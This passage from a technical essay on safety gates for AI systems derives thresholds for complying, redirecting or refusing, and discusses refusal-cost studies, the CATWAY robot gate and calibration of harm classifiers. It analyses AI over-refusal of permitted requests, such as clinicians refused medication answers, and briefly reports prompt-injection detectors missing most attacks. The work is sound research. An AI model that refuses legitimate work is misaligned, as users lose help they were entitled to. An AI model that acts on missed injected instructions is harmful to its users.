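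User satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of loss. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses, which included correct answers, fabricated ones and, for most participants, refusals. The participants were more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals, even though they rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An operator who took losses directly from these satisfaction scores would therefore assign a smaller loss to fabricating an answer than to refusing.

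The same experiment suggests that the loss per refusal depends on how many refusals a user gets. When the system refused 2 of the 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused 4, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The system refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, so the result may not carry over to safety refusals. If it does, designers can't rely on explanations to keep r0 low when a gate refuses often.

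What users do after a refusal is harder to fake than a rating. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimates the effect of refusals on this behaviour. Because a chatbot's output is partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and the study compares what users do next in each case. In 7 of 13 well-measured combinations of model and user group, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. For GPT-4o, the reduction was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts, so operators should measure the effect on their own users rather than rely on a published figure.

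Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would have given badly wrong results for some models. For Koala-13b, this comparison showed a 21-point drop in users continuing the conversation after a refusal. But people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway, and the drop shrank to about 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. Continuing is also not always a good sign. In the one group where refusals seemed to increase engagement, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

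The effect is larger when measured by users' votes. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two responses. As Kireyev reports, refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use such votes to model how moderation policies affect market share, which could help a company estimate its own part of the loss in money. But voters compare two answers side by side, while most users see only one.

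These figures are averages, and some wrongful refusals are much worse than others. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). Many of those 10 concerned psychiatric medication or came from clinicians asking about a patient's care. A clinician who is refused probably loses far more than someone who wanted a joke. An operator who sees refusals concentrated in such a group should give it a larger r0.

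The wording of a refusal also affects the loss. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 16 models it studied justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which may leave users feeling shamed or provoked. For one version of GPT-4, Kireyev found that short refusals reduced engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The comparison is rough, but it is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that giving a reason helps. Better wording lowers r0 without helping harmful users, so an operator should improve the wording before adjusting the thresholds.

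### Filling in the redirection rows

For each form of redirection, the operator has to estimate what a benign user loses, what a harmful user still gains, and how much delay or labour it involves. The examples below set c1 at 100, which is close to the ratio implied by a two-action threshold of 0.01. The d0 of 0.4 for partial answers comes from Zheng and colleagues, and the other numbers are assumptions.

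A partial answer involves no waiting and no extra staff, so the main uncertainty is how much it helps a harmful user. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines a "leakage rate", the share of a model's alternative answers that are unsafe. If an unsafe alternative is as useful to a harmful user as a full answer, d1 is the leakage rate multiplied by c1. With c1 at 100, a leakage rate of 30% would make d1 30.

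With a d0 of 0.4, a partial answer is worth giving only if it lets through less than 60% of the damage, because d0 and the fraction of damage let through must add up to less than one. Safer, related information has a d0 of nearly 0.8, so it must let through less than about a quarter. That may be hard to achieve, since in tests by Uppaal and colleagues, answers that recast a request as a safer task were still unsafe more than a third as often as direct ones. The two studies used different prompts, so this result suggests a possible problem but doesn't provide an estimate of the damage let through.

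Operators who want good partial answers will probably have to train models to give them. Li and colleagues gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts, and the models complied fully 17% of the time and partially only 4%. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal.

A clarifying question delays everyone, and its value depends on the replies. Suppose the gate must comply or refuse after hearing the reply. Let k be the loss from the delay, g the share of benign users whose reply satisfies the gate, and h the share of harmful users whose reply does. Then:

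- d0 = k + (1 − g)
- d1 = h × c1

For this row, the condition for a middle band simplifies to g − h > k. A question is therefore worth asking only if benign users pass more often than harmful ones, by a margin larger than the loss from the delay. If k is 0.05 and 95% of benign users and half of harmful users pass, then d0 is 0.10 and d1 is 50.

An operator who redirects requests to a weaker model can estimate both losses by running the weaker and stronger models on the same tests. If the weaker model fails on a quarter of the benign tasks that the stronger one completes, and a failure is as bad as a refusal, d0 is 0.25. If it gives harmful users a fifth as much help as the stronger one, d1 is 20. Both losses depend on the difficulty of the task. On an easy request, the two models do equally well, so d0 is 0 and d1 is 100.

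Human review adds labour, which counts as a loss for both benign and harmful requests. Vickers and colleagues estimate the harm of a medical test by asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one true case if the test were perfect. An operator can similarly ask how many requests a faultless reviewer should check to catch one harmful one. If the answer is 500, each check adds a loss of 100/500, or 0.2. If the delay also adds a loss of 0.3 for a benign user, and reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of benign requests and approve 2% of harmful ones, then d0, the loss for a benign request, is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05, or 0.55, and d1, the loss for a harmful request, is 0.2 + 0.02 × 100, or 2.2.

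The 2% is realistic only if the reviewer knows more than the gate. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, study systems that can answer with a weak model, pass the question to a stronger model or a human expert for a fixed penalty, or abstain for a separate fixed penalty. A chemistry expert can tell whether a procedure is dangerous, but is no better than the gate at telling whether the person who sent the fireworks question is planning a display. Peale and colleagues suggest abstaining or asking the user when a question is ambiguous in this way.

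### How the form of redirection moves the thresholds

The next table gives the thresholds for a gate that has only one form of redirection.

| Form | Benign (d0) | Harmful (d1) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.10 | 50 | 0.0020 | 0.018 |
| Weaker model | 0.25 | 20 | 0.0031 | 0.036 |
| Partial answer | 0.40 | 30 | 0.0057 | 0.020 |
| Human review | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.0056 | 0.170 |

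Across the four forms of redirection, the lower threshold varies by a factor of about three and the upper one by a factor of nearly ten. At p = 0.1, a gate with human reviewers should send them the request, while a gate with any of the other three forms should refuse it. Two companies with the same view of the harm could therefore refuse very different numbers of requests because only one employs reviewers.

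An operator can also keep several forms of redirection and have the gate take the action with the smallest expected loss at each p. With these numbers, the gate complies when p is below 0.0020, asks a question up to 0.0050, uses the weaker model up to about 0.017, sends the request to a reviewer up to 0.17 and refuses above that. As p rises, each successive action inconveniences benign users more and helps harmful ones less.

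The partial answer is never the best action, because the weaker model has smaller losses in both columns. The partial answer would be best at some values of p if it let through less than about 11% of the damage. If a longer queue raised the loss from delay from 0.3 to 0.7, human review would no longer be the best action at any p, and the gate should refuse everything with p above 0.036. An operator who relies on reviewers therefore needs to update the table when the queue gets longer.

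### When people disagree about the losses

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about c1, in which case they can enter a range. Suppose the estimates of c1 within a safety team range from 50 to 200. The members agree that the weaker model is the only form of redirection, that its d0 is 0.25 and that it lets through 20% of the damage.

| c1 | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
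| 50 | 0.0062 | 0.070 |
| 125 | 0.0025 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.0016 | 0.018 |

Everyone on the team would comply below 0.0016, redirect between 0.0062 and 0.018, and refuse above 0.070. They disagree only about requests between 0.0016 and 0.0062 and between 0.018 and 0.070, so they can limit the discussion to those. If few requests fall in these ranges, resolving the disagreement may not be worth the effort.

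The gate still has to output one action for each request. Lang (2014), in *Decision-theoretic rough sets-based three-way approximations of interval-valued fuzzy sets*, turns interval-valued losses into single values before computing thresholds. A simple formula for this is (1 − θ) times the low end plus θ times the high end, which Lang applies to degrees of membership in a set. A θ of 0.5 gives the midpoint, 125, and a larger θ gives a more pessimistic estimate of harm.

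Choosing θ is as arbitrary as choosing the loss it replaces when the range reflects a difference in values, since no formula can decide whose values should count. But if the range reflects one person's uncertainty about the facts, there is a correct choice. Expected loss is proportional to c1 in this example, so the gate should use the mean of that person's estimates. When the range covers several orders of magnitude, the high end will dominate the mean, and a "typical" value in the middle will be too low.

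The strictest form of worst-case planning ignores p and picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. That loss is 1 for refusing, 20 for redirecting to the weaker model and 100 for complying, so a gate following this rule would refuse every request. No company could run a gate that way, and the rule ignores the evidence the gate is meant to use.

A milder version keeps p but takes c1 from the top of the range, which gives thresholds of 0.0016 and 0.018. Overestimating the harm annoys users, whereas underestimating it injures people who never used the system. Defenders of this version can cite that asymmetry, but c1 already accounts for it, so using the top of the range counts it twice. The rule also depends on which loss the operator is pessimistic about. An operator whose worst case is a clinician who can't get an answer about a patient's medication would raise r0 and refuse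 less.

Catastrophic harms create a different problem, because one enormous number can make every other entry irrelevant. If an operator sets c1 to a billion and the weaker model lets through 20% of the damage, the gate should refuse any request with more than about four chances in a billion of being harmful. No classifier can establish that any biology question is that safe, so the gate would refuse them all.

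Using the three factors is part of the answer. The catastrophe has a severity of a billion, but the loss from answering one harmful request about a pathogen was 1,000 in the earlier table. The losses to benign users also add up. If people send a million benign biology requests a day, refusing them all for 1,000 days, at a loss of 1 each, causes a total loss of a billion. A complete block would then be justified only if it prevented at least one such catastrophe about every three years.

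The value of 1,000 for c1 rests on a guess, because nobody has data on how often a good answer leads to a pandemic. If the true chance is 100 times higher, c1 is 100,000. For these subjects, an operator can use the arithmetic to work out what they must believe for a given threshold to make sense, but not to check whether that belief is true. Caution is reasonable while the guess is so poor, and so is spending money to improve it, for example by testing how much a model helps people with the difficult steps.

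Others hold that some requests call for a fixed prohibition without any weighing. One argument is that a company has no right to trade strangers' lives against its customers' convenience, however many customers there are. A more practical argument is that attackers can lower p by inventing a respectable purpose, but doing so doesn't get them past a rule that ignores purpose. A fixed rule is also easier for outsiders to check.

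The main difficulty with this view is that the operator still has to decide whether a request falls under the rule. A question about how a nerve agent affects the body may be a step towards making one, and a classifier can give only a probability that it is. An operator who refuses whenever that probability is above zero will refuse most chemistry questions. Raising the cut-off lets more students get answers but also lets some forbidden requests through, so the operator is again weighing one loss against the other.

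Being unsure what someone is asking is different from being willing to trade lives for convenience, as a defender of prohibitions can point out. But somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and the number of students the gate refuses depends on it.

The practical argument holds up better, and a person who believes in weighing losses can accept it. If attackers can manipulate p, or the estimates are very poor, a fixed rule may have a lower expected loss than case-by-case decisions. The rule works best when it covers a narrow class with almost no benign requests, such as requests for complete instructions for making a nerve agent. The two views agree in practice about that class, but they disagree about subjects such as virology, where many of the people asking are researchers and a prohibition imposes large losses on them, whether or not anyone counts those losses.

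## A rule for more than two kinds of request, tested on robot instructions

The two-threshold rule assumes that every request is either benign or harmful, but some requests fit neither class well. In Derner's example, someone tells a robot arm to put a bolt in tray 1, but the work cell stocks three types of bolt. The instruction is harmless, but the robot can't tell which type the person wants, so it should ask. If the person instead wants it to use a tool it doesn't have, asking wouldn't help, so it should refuse. A gate that uses only the probability of harm, p, would comply in both cases, because p is close to zero.

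### Losses for four kinds of instruction

Derner's gate, CATWAY, sorts instructions into four classes. A clear instruction is feasible and permitted, and has one reasonable reading. An ambiguous one has several permitted readings that would lead the robot to do different things. An infeasible one needs an object, place or capability that the robot lacks. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it. An instruction that is both infeasible and unsafe counts as unsafe.

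| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The clear and unsafe columns are the same as the earlier columns for benign and harmful requests. The two middle columns are new. Refusing is correct for both infeasible and unsafe instructions, but executing an infeasible one has a loss of only 3, presumably because the robot just fails at the task. Asking is correct only for ambiguous instructions.

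The rule for choosing an action stays the same: take the one with the smallest expected loss. Lingras, Chen and Miao (2008) had already extended decision-theoretic rough sets to several classes in this way, with a loss for every pair of action and class. Here the expected losses are:

- execute: 5 p(ambiguous) + 3 p(infeasible) + 20 p(unsafe)
- ask: p(clear) + p(infeasible) + 2 p(unsafe)
- refuse: 4 p(clear) + 3 p(ambiguous)

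Executing has a smaller expected loss than asking when

p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(infeasible) + 18 p(unsafe)

Each weight on the right is the loss from executing minus the loss from asking, so the 18 comes from 20 − 2. Refusing has a smaller expected loss than asking when 3 p(clear) + 3 p(ambiguous) is less than p(infeasible) + 2 p(unsafe). Because the four probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to

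4 p(infeasible) + 5 p(unsafe) > 3

In all other cases, the gate asks. It doesn't need to compare executing with refusing directly, because Derner proves that, with this table, if either one has a smaller loss than asking, it also has a smaller loss than the other.

The next table gives the expected losses for two instructions that differ only slightly.

| Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe | Execute | Ask | Refuse |
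|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 3.78 |
| 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 3.70 |

For the first instruction, the weighted sum is 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.36, or 0.70. This is less than 0.90, so the gate executes it. For the second, the sum is 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.72, or 1.06, which is more than 0.88. The refusal sum is 0.28, far below 3, so the gate asks.

Moving two percentage points from "clear" to "unsafe" changed the action. If the same two points had moved to "infeasible", the weighted sum would have been 0.74 and the gate would still have executed. A gate that merged the infeasible and unsafe classes because both call for a refusal could not treat these two cases differently.

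The gate refuses only when an instruction is fairly likely to be unsafe or infeasible. If the instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the gate refuses when p(unsafe) is above 0.6. If it can only be clear or infeasible, the threshold is a p(infeasible) of 0.75. If it can only be clear or ambiguous, the gate never refuses. Raising the loss from unsafe execution changes only the weight of 18, so, as in the two-class case, the gate asks more questions but doesn't refuse more often.

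### When a question is worth asking

After CATWAY asks a question, it adds the person's reply to the instruction, estimates the four probabilities again, and must then execute or refuse. Yao compares this kind of sequence to how a doctor treats some patients, sends others home and orders further tests for the rest, and traces the basic idea to the statistician Wald's work on sequential hypothesis testing.

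Derner proves that asking is best when

loss from the question + expected loss of the second decision < loss of the better immediate action

Suppose any question has a loss of 1 and the reply always reveals the right action, so the decision after the reply has no loss. For the first instruction in the table, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.76, so a question isn't worth asking. For the second instruction, acting at once has an expected loss of 1.16, so asking reduces the loss by 0.16. But if replies are sometimes misleading and the decision after the reply has an expected loss above 0.16, the robot should execute the second instruction without asking.

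In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same criterion to software agents. They define the net value of a question as the expected improvement in the final decision minus the effort the question demands of the user. The more common approach, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, ignores the stakes. One of their tests mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, and a single confidence threshold can't suit both. Across four kinds of task and several assumed levels of effort per question, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

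A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful, if every likely reply leads to the same action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, which chooses questions for their effect on the final answer, with methods that choose questions to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-based methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions and got answers of about the same quality. In a second test, on household tasks such as cooking an omelette to someone's taste, the paper's method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users, so the reduction in questions could be different with real people.

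We can also use the criterion to check the "ask" row of the loss table. If questions have a loss of 1 and second decisions are perfect, every entry in the row should be 1. Derner's entry for unsafe instructions is 2, which is right if the robot gives in to an insistent person one time in twenty, since 1 + 20 × 1/20 = 2. The entry of 0 for ambiguous instructions doesn't fit, because even a justified question takes up the person's time. Changing it to 1 would lower the weight on p(ambiguous) from 5 to 4, so the robot would guess a little more often.

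Derner tried replacing the row with losses estimated from 141 instructions with scripted replies. When the total loss included the question and the second decision, this variant did slightly worse than the original on household instructions (0.637 per instruction against 0.615) and about equally well elsewhere (0.348 against 0.352). Looking one step ahead brought no clear gain here, although it is sound in theory.

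The gate also accepts more risk in the second decision, because it can no longer ask for clarification. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, CATWAY at first executes only when p(unsafe) is below 1/19, but after a reply it executes whenever p(unsafe) is below 1/6. Suppose p(unsafe) is 0.1, the robot asks for clarification, and the person says "yes, go ahead". If that reply leaves the probability at 0.1, the expected loss is 2.0 for executing and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot executes. An operator who finds this unacceptable has probably set the loss from unsafe execution too low. If that loss were 100 instead of 20, the limit after a reply would be about 0.04, and the robot would refuse.

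### Ten identical answers

The rule needs four probabilities, and many commercial models don't reveal any. A common substitute is to put the same question to the model several times and count the answers. Derner had each model classify every instruction ten times. Ten votes for "clear" can't mean that the instruction is certainly clear, so the estimate adds a small number ν to each of the four counts:

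probability of a class = (votes for the class + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

Labelled examples determine ν. The more often a model's unanimous votes turn out to be wrong, the larger ν becomes.

If all ten votes are for "clear" and ν is 0.4, p(clear) is 0.897 and each of the other classes gets 0.034. The weights on those other classes add up to 25, so the weighted sum is 0.86 and the gate executes. If ν is 0.5, p(clear) is 0.875, the weighted sum is 1.04 and the gate asks. The gate switches from executing to asking at ν = 5/12, or about 0.417.

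This matters because the models voted unanimously on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions. For these, the gate is a fixed lookup. A unanimous "ambiguous" leads to a question, and a unanimous "infeasible" or "unsafe" leads to a refusal. A unanimous "clear" leads either always to execution or always to a question, depending on whether the fitted ν is above or below 5/12.

For two of the six model configurations, ν fell on the wrong side of 5/12, and the gate that relied on votes alone never executed a clear instruction in any test. One was Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, whose ν was 0.447. When Derner refitted ν on random resamples of the calibration data, it came out above 5/12 in 51% of them, so the gate was about equally likely to execute most clear instructions or to ask about them, depending on the calibration sample.

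This caution was defensible on household instructions, where 38 of this model's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. On instructions for two other robots, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, and the gate asked an unnecessary question each time. The gate's average loss on those robots' instructions was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for asking the model what the robot should do.

CATWAY avoids this by adding three scores to the vote. The model rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in one additional answer. A logistic regression then combines these scores with the votes into four probabilities, so two instructions with the same unanimous vote can get different probabilities if one has a higher risk score. For Gemma without reasoning, this cut the loss on the new robots from 0.271 to 0.028. A short reasoning step before each answer also helped, because it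 made the votes more accurate and moved ν well below 5/12.

Any gate with a low threshold could have this problem. A probability based on ten votes can change only in steps of almost 0.1, but the two instructions worked through above have probabilities that differ by 0.02 and call for different actions.

### The test on three sets of instructions

Derner fitted CATWAY on 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for three tests. The first used 441 other household instructions, most of them from published datasets. The second used 181 instructions written for two new robots, an arm in an assembly cell and a delivery robot in a research building, each with ten written safety rules. Most of these instructions came in groups of four, with clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe versions of the same task. The third used 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark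 that other researchers had introduced in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026). The benchmark contains no unsafe instructions.

The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, all small and inexpensive. Each ran with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives the average loss per instruction over these six configurations for CATWAY and some of the alternatives.

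| Method | Model calls | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Votes alone, same loss rule | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Votes with a conformal set rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
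| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

With the direct prompt, the model chooses whether to execute, ask or refuse. The unguarded agent writes the robot a plan, which may begin with a question or a refusal. CATWAY-Lite replaces the ten votes with one answer in which the model gives the four probabilities itself.

On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the three methods that rely on a single model call. CATWAY was tested against each of these methods in six configurations, giving 18 comparisons per instruction set. It was significantly better in all 18 on household instructions, in 9 on the new robots and in 10 on TRUST-NAV (9 if near-identical instructions count as one), and it was never significantly worse. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since CATWAY had learned from 432 labelled examples and the other methods used none.

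The prompt that states the losses is the most interesting alternative to CATWAY because it needs no labelled data and only a single call. On each set outside household instructions, CATWAY was significantly better than this prompt in only 2 of 6 configurations, Haiku and Luna without reasoning. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found a similar pattern in *Act or Escalate?*, where models had to either act on a prediction or pass it to a person. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. When the model could also reason at length, the share rose to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, stating the ratio raised the share from 65% to 76%, and adding more reasoning raised it to 87%.

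They also fine-tuned Qwen on worked examples of the calculation, after which it chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But the prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. Without that figure, the model generated its own, and its score fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn to calculate expected loss quite easily, but finding the right probability is harder.

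The conformal set rule lists every class it can't rule out at a chosen error rate. The system acts if those classes all call for the same action, and otherwise asks. The rule doesn't use the loss table, yet it did as well as CATWAY on the new robots, and its average loss on TRUST-NAV was slightly lower. It did worse on household instructions, but significantly so only for the two configurations in which votes alone had failed. Outside the domain where Derner fitted the gate, there is little evidence that deriving the decision from losses beats a sensible rule that ignores them.

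The household results favour the loss rule. When both rules used CATWAY's probabilities, the average loss was 0.277 with the loss rule and 0.381 with a similar set-based rule. Derner points out that this result is partly by construction, because the loss rule minimises the quantity that the test measures.

### Unsafe instructions and the number of questions

The household and new-robot tests gave each of the six configurations 142 unsafe instructions, for 852 decisions in total. CATWAY refused immediately in 849 cases and asked about the instruction in the other three. In those three, a scripted person replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead.", and the robot still refused. No configuration carried out an unsafe instruction, but with only 142 instructions each, this result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2% for any single configuration.

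Like CATWAY, the vote-only gate and the conformal set rule executed no unsafe instructions. The direct prompt executed one, and the prompt that states the losses executed four at the first decision, too few for the difference from CATWAY to be statistically significant. The large differences in average loss therefore come mostly from ambiguous and infeasible instructions, which a gate with only a benign and a harmful class would not have separated.

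CATWAY also asked questions more often than the direct prompt, doing so for 29% of household instructions compared with 23%. It executed 72% of the clear household instructions straight away, while the direct prompt executed 92%. With the new robots, CATWAY executed 93% of clear instructions.

### How much weight the results can bear

The main weakness is that some of CATWAY's advantage may come from hindsight. Derner chose it from 120 variants by a mechanical rule that used only calibration data, but defined both the variants and the rule after seeing test results. Before the scoring, Derner had already set the loss table and planned to compare the vote-only gate with the direct prompt and the unguarded agent on the new robots. The vote-only gate was significantly better in 8 of those 10 cases and significantly worse in one, Gemma without reasoning. This supports the general approach and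 also shows why Derner looked for a better estimate.

Derner was also the only person to check the labels. In a blind check of 608 instructions, Derner chose the intended label for 197 of the 200 written for the new robots but for only 34 of 40 clear kitchen instructions. Most of the labels from public household datasets got no blind check. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the instructions for the new robots, and a smaller model from the same family was one of the models tested.

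The models read a description of a scene and produced text, but no robot acted on that text. The results therefore cover decisions about instructions and not what can go wrong when a robot carries them out. The people who answered the robot's questions followed a script, while real replies may be vague, mistaken or dishonest.

The losses are Derner's own preferences, but the results don't depend heavily on the loss from unsafe execution. When that loss varied from 5 to 100, CATWAY's average loss on the new robots stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. The loss from asking matters more. When Derner halved the "ask" row, the conformal set rule did clearly better than CATWAY on the new robots (0.048 against 0.087), and the prompt that states the losses did clearly better than CATWAY on TRUST-NAV (0.112 against 0.159).

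### From robots to chat systems

A chat system can use the same four classes. "Fix the bug" is ambiguous if the program has several bugs, and a request to summarise an attachment that never arrived is infeasible. Complying with an infeasible request usually means making something up, and the results of Nahar and colleagues suggest that satisfaction ratings would not reveal the resulting loss.

The fireworks question has one reading, and the uncertainty is about who is asking. Dual-use requests like this are therefore not ambiguous in Derner's sense, although people often call them that. In the four-class table, the uncertainty is between "clear" and "unsafe", where executing requires a p(unsafe) below 1/19. Treating the request as "ambiguous" would be a mistake, because that column assumes that any permitted reading the person confirms is safe to carry out.

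The same distinction determines how far a gate can rely on replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues model the user and the assistant as sharing one goal, so a user's answer to a question may be unclear but not deceptive. This assumption is reasonable for someone who wants an omelette made with non-dairy milk, but not for someone who wants a bomb. None of these experiments measured how often harmful users reveal their intent in their replies.

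Chat systems can also often answer first and let the user correct them. If a question and a correction take the same effort, answering at once is better whenever the first guess has any chance of being right, because a correction is needed only when the guess is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when users could correct a wrong answer, their method asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall. Answering first works only for ambiguous requests, because a user who wanted a harmful answer won't correct it, and a correction could not take it back.

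A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, may not be enough to implement this rule. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tests several such instructions, including some that tell the model to ask one question when missing context could change whether it should answer or refuse, which is close to the value-of-information criterion. But as the paper's title indicates, system prompts mostly make a model more or less inclined to refuse and do less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Models also start with very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models was equally likely to act and to escalate, and it ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 90% for four of them. The same instruction could therefore produce quite different thresholds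 in different models.

Derner's results are more likely to hold for agents that use software tools than for a chatbot answering questions about chemistry, because these agents, like robots, take concrete actions that a gate can check against a known state. Most of Chen and colleagues' criteria for asking a person can be checked this way. Examples include a payment with no amount, a name that matches several contacts, or a request to delete the "last batch" when nobody has verified which batch that is. Chen and colleagues also let stored preferences change the decision, so the same action may go ahead for a user who has been permissive before but prompt a question for a cautious one.

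Derner's specific numbers should be used only for robots. Asking about a clear instruction has a quarter of the loss of refusing it, whereas the earlier chat example assumed a tenth. Simpler methods matched CATWAY when asking had a lower loss. Eleven model calls per request would also be a lot for a service with a billion users, though an operator could reserve them for requests that a simpler check leaves undecided.

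The fitted probabilities transfer even less well to other settings. In the calibration set, 22% of the instructions were unsafe. If a gate fitted on such data gave a chat request a p(unsafe) of 0.5, and only 0.1% of the real traffic was harmful, the odds would be about 280 times too high and the correct probability would be about 0.0035. With Derner's losses, the gate would ask a question when it should comply. Correcting this requires a reliable estimate of the new base rate. When Derner tried to infer the new mix of classes from the models' unlabelled answers, the average loss on the new robots rose from 0.052 to 0.213.

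## Turning classifier scores into probabilities

The thresholds derived from the losses apply to the probability of harm p, but a classifier outputs a score, which may be badly calibrated. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. The larger of two Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifiers missed 93% of the attacks at a cut-off of 0.5, and the missed attacks had an average score of 0.011. This average is close to the lower threshold of 1/96 from the worked example, so a gate that used these scores as probabilities would have let many of the attacks through.

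*Confidence Is Not a Promise* measures the effect of this mistake in typed decision models, which choose among options supplied by the caller and attach a probability to each. The models picked the intent of a request to a voice assistant from five options, and a gate either acted on the choice or sent it to a person for review. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review, the gate should act only when the choice has a probability above 0.9 of being right. With the raw scores of an open-weight model called Laya, this rule had an average loss equivalent to 0.99 reviews per request, about the same as reviewing everything. Calibrating the scores reduced the loss to 0.79. When a wrong action was a hundred times as bad as a review, the loss was 3.04 with raw scores and 1.28 with calibrated ones, so even the calibrated gate did worse than reviewing every request.

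### Collecting labels and fitting a map

The operator first needs a sample of real traffic in which people have labelled each request as harmful or benign. The sample must include requests that the gate answered, because flagged requests alone provide no information about the ones the classifier missed. For this reason, the audit's experiments on changing traffic also label a random 5% of the cases that the gate decides alone. An operator can label a larger share of the high-scoring requests to find more harmful ones, as long as they weight each label by the number of requests it represents.

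Labellers rarely learn what a user did with an answer, so they judge intent from the conversation and the account. Calibrating against their labels therefore gives the probability that a labeller would call the request harmful. If labellers are too suspicious of chemistry questions, the calibrated probabilities for those questions will be too high.

The next step is to fit a calibration map, a function that turns each score s into a probability. Three common maps work as follows, where z is the logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s):

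- Temperature scaling divides z by a number T and converts the result back to a probability.
- Logistic regression, also known as Platt scaling, replaces z with az + b.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises.

For temperature scaling and logistic regression, the operator chooses the parameters that minimise log loss on the labelled sample. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. But every temperature leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so temperature scaling can't correct scores that are too high across the whole range. Logistic regression can correct them through its constant b, so it is a better default for a gate whose classifier was trained on an unrealistic share of harmful requests. Isotonic regression can fit more complicated errors but needs more labels.

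If the classifier scores a benign request above a harmful one, none of these maps can reverse that order. Temperature scaling raised the average score of the attacks that Prompt Guard missed from 0.011 to 0.29, but Prompt Guard still missed all of them at a cut-off of 0.5. The maps also can't restore detail missing from the classifier's output. Jev, a commercial model in the audit, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. A reported score of 0.01 could therefore have been above or below 1/96 before rounding.

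The losses should play no part in the fitting. According to the audit, choosing a temperature to minimise the loss would distort the probability that the threshold formula needs. Peale and colleagues prove that, in the routing systems they study, a single predictor that meets a demanding form of calibration can be used for every combination of losses. For each combination, it does about as well as a router built for that combination from the same model's predictions.

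### Checking the map near the thresholds

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, compares the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps. The metric is a poor test for a safety gate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that gives every request a probability of 0.001 has an error of zero, even though it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

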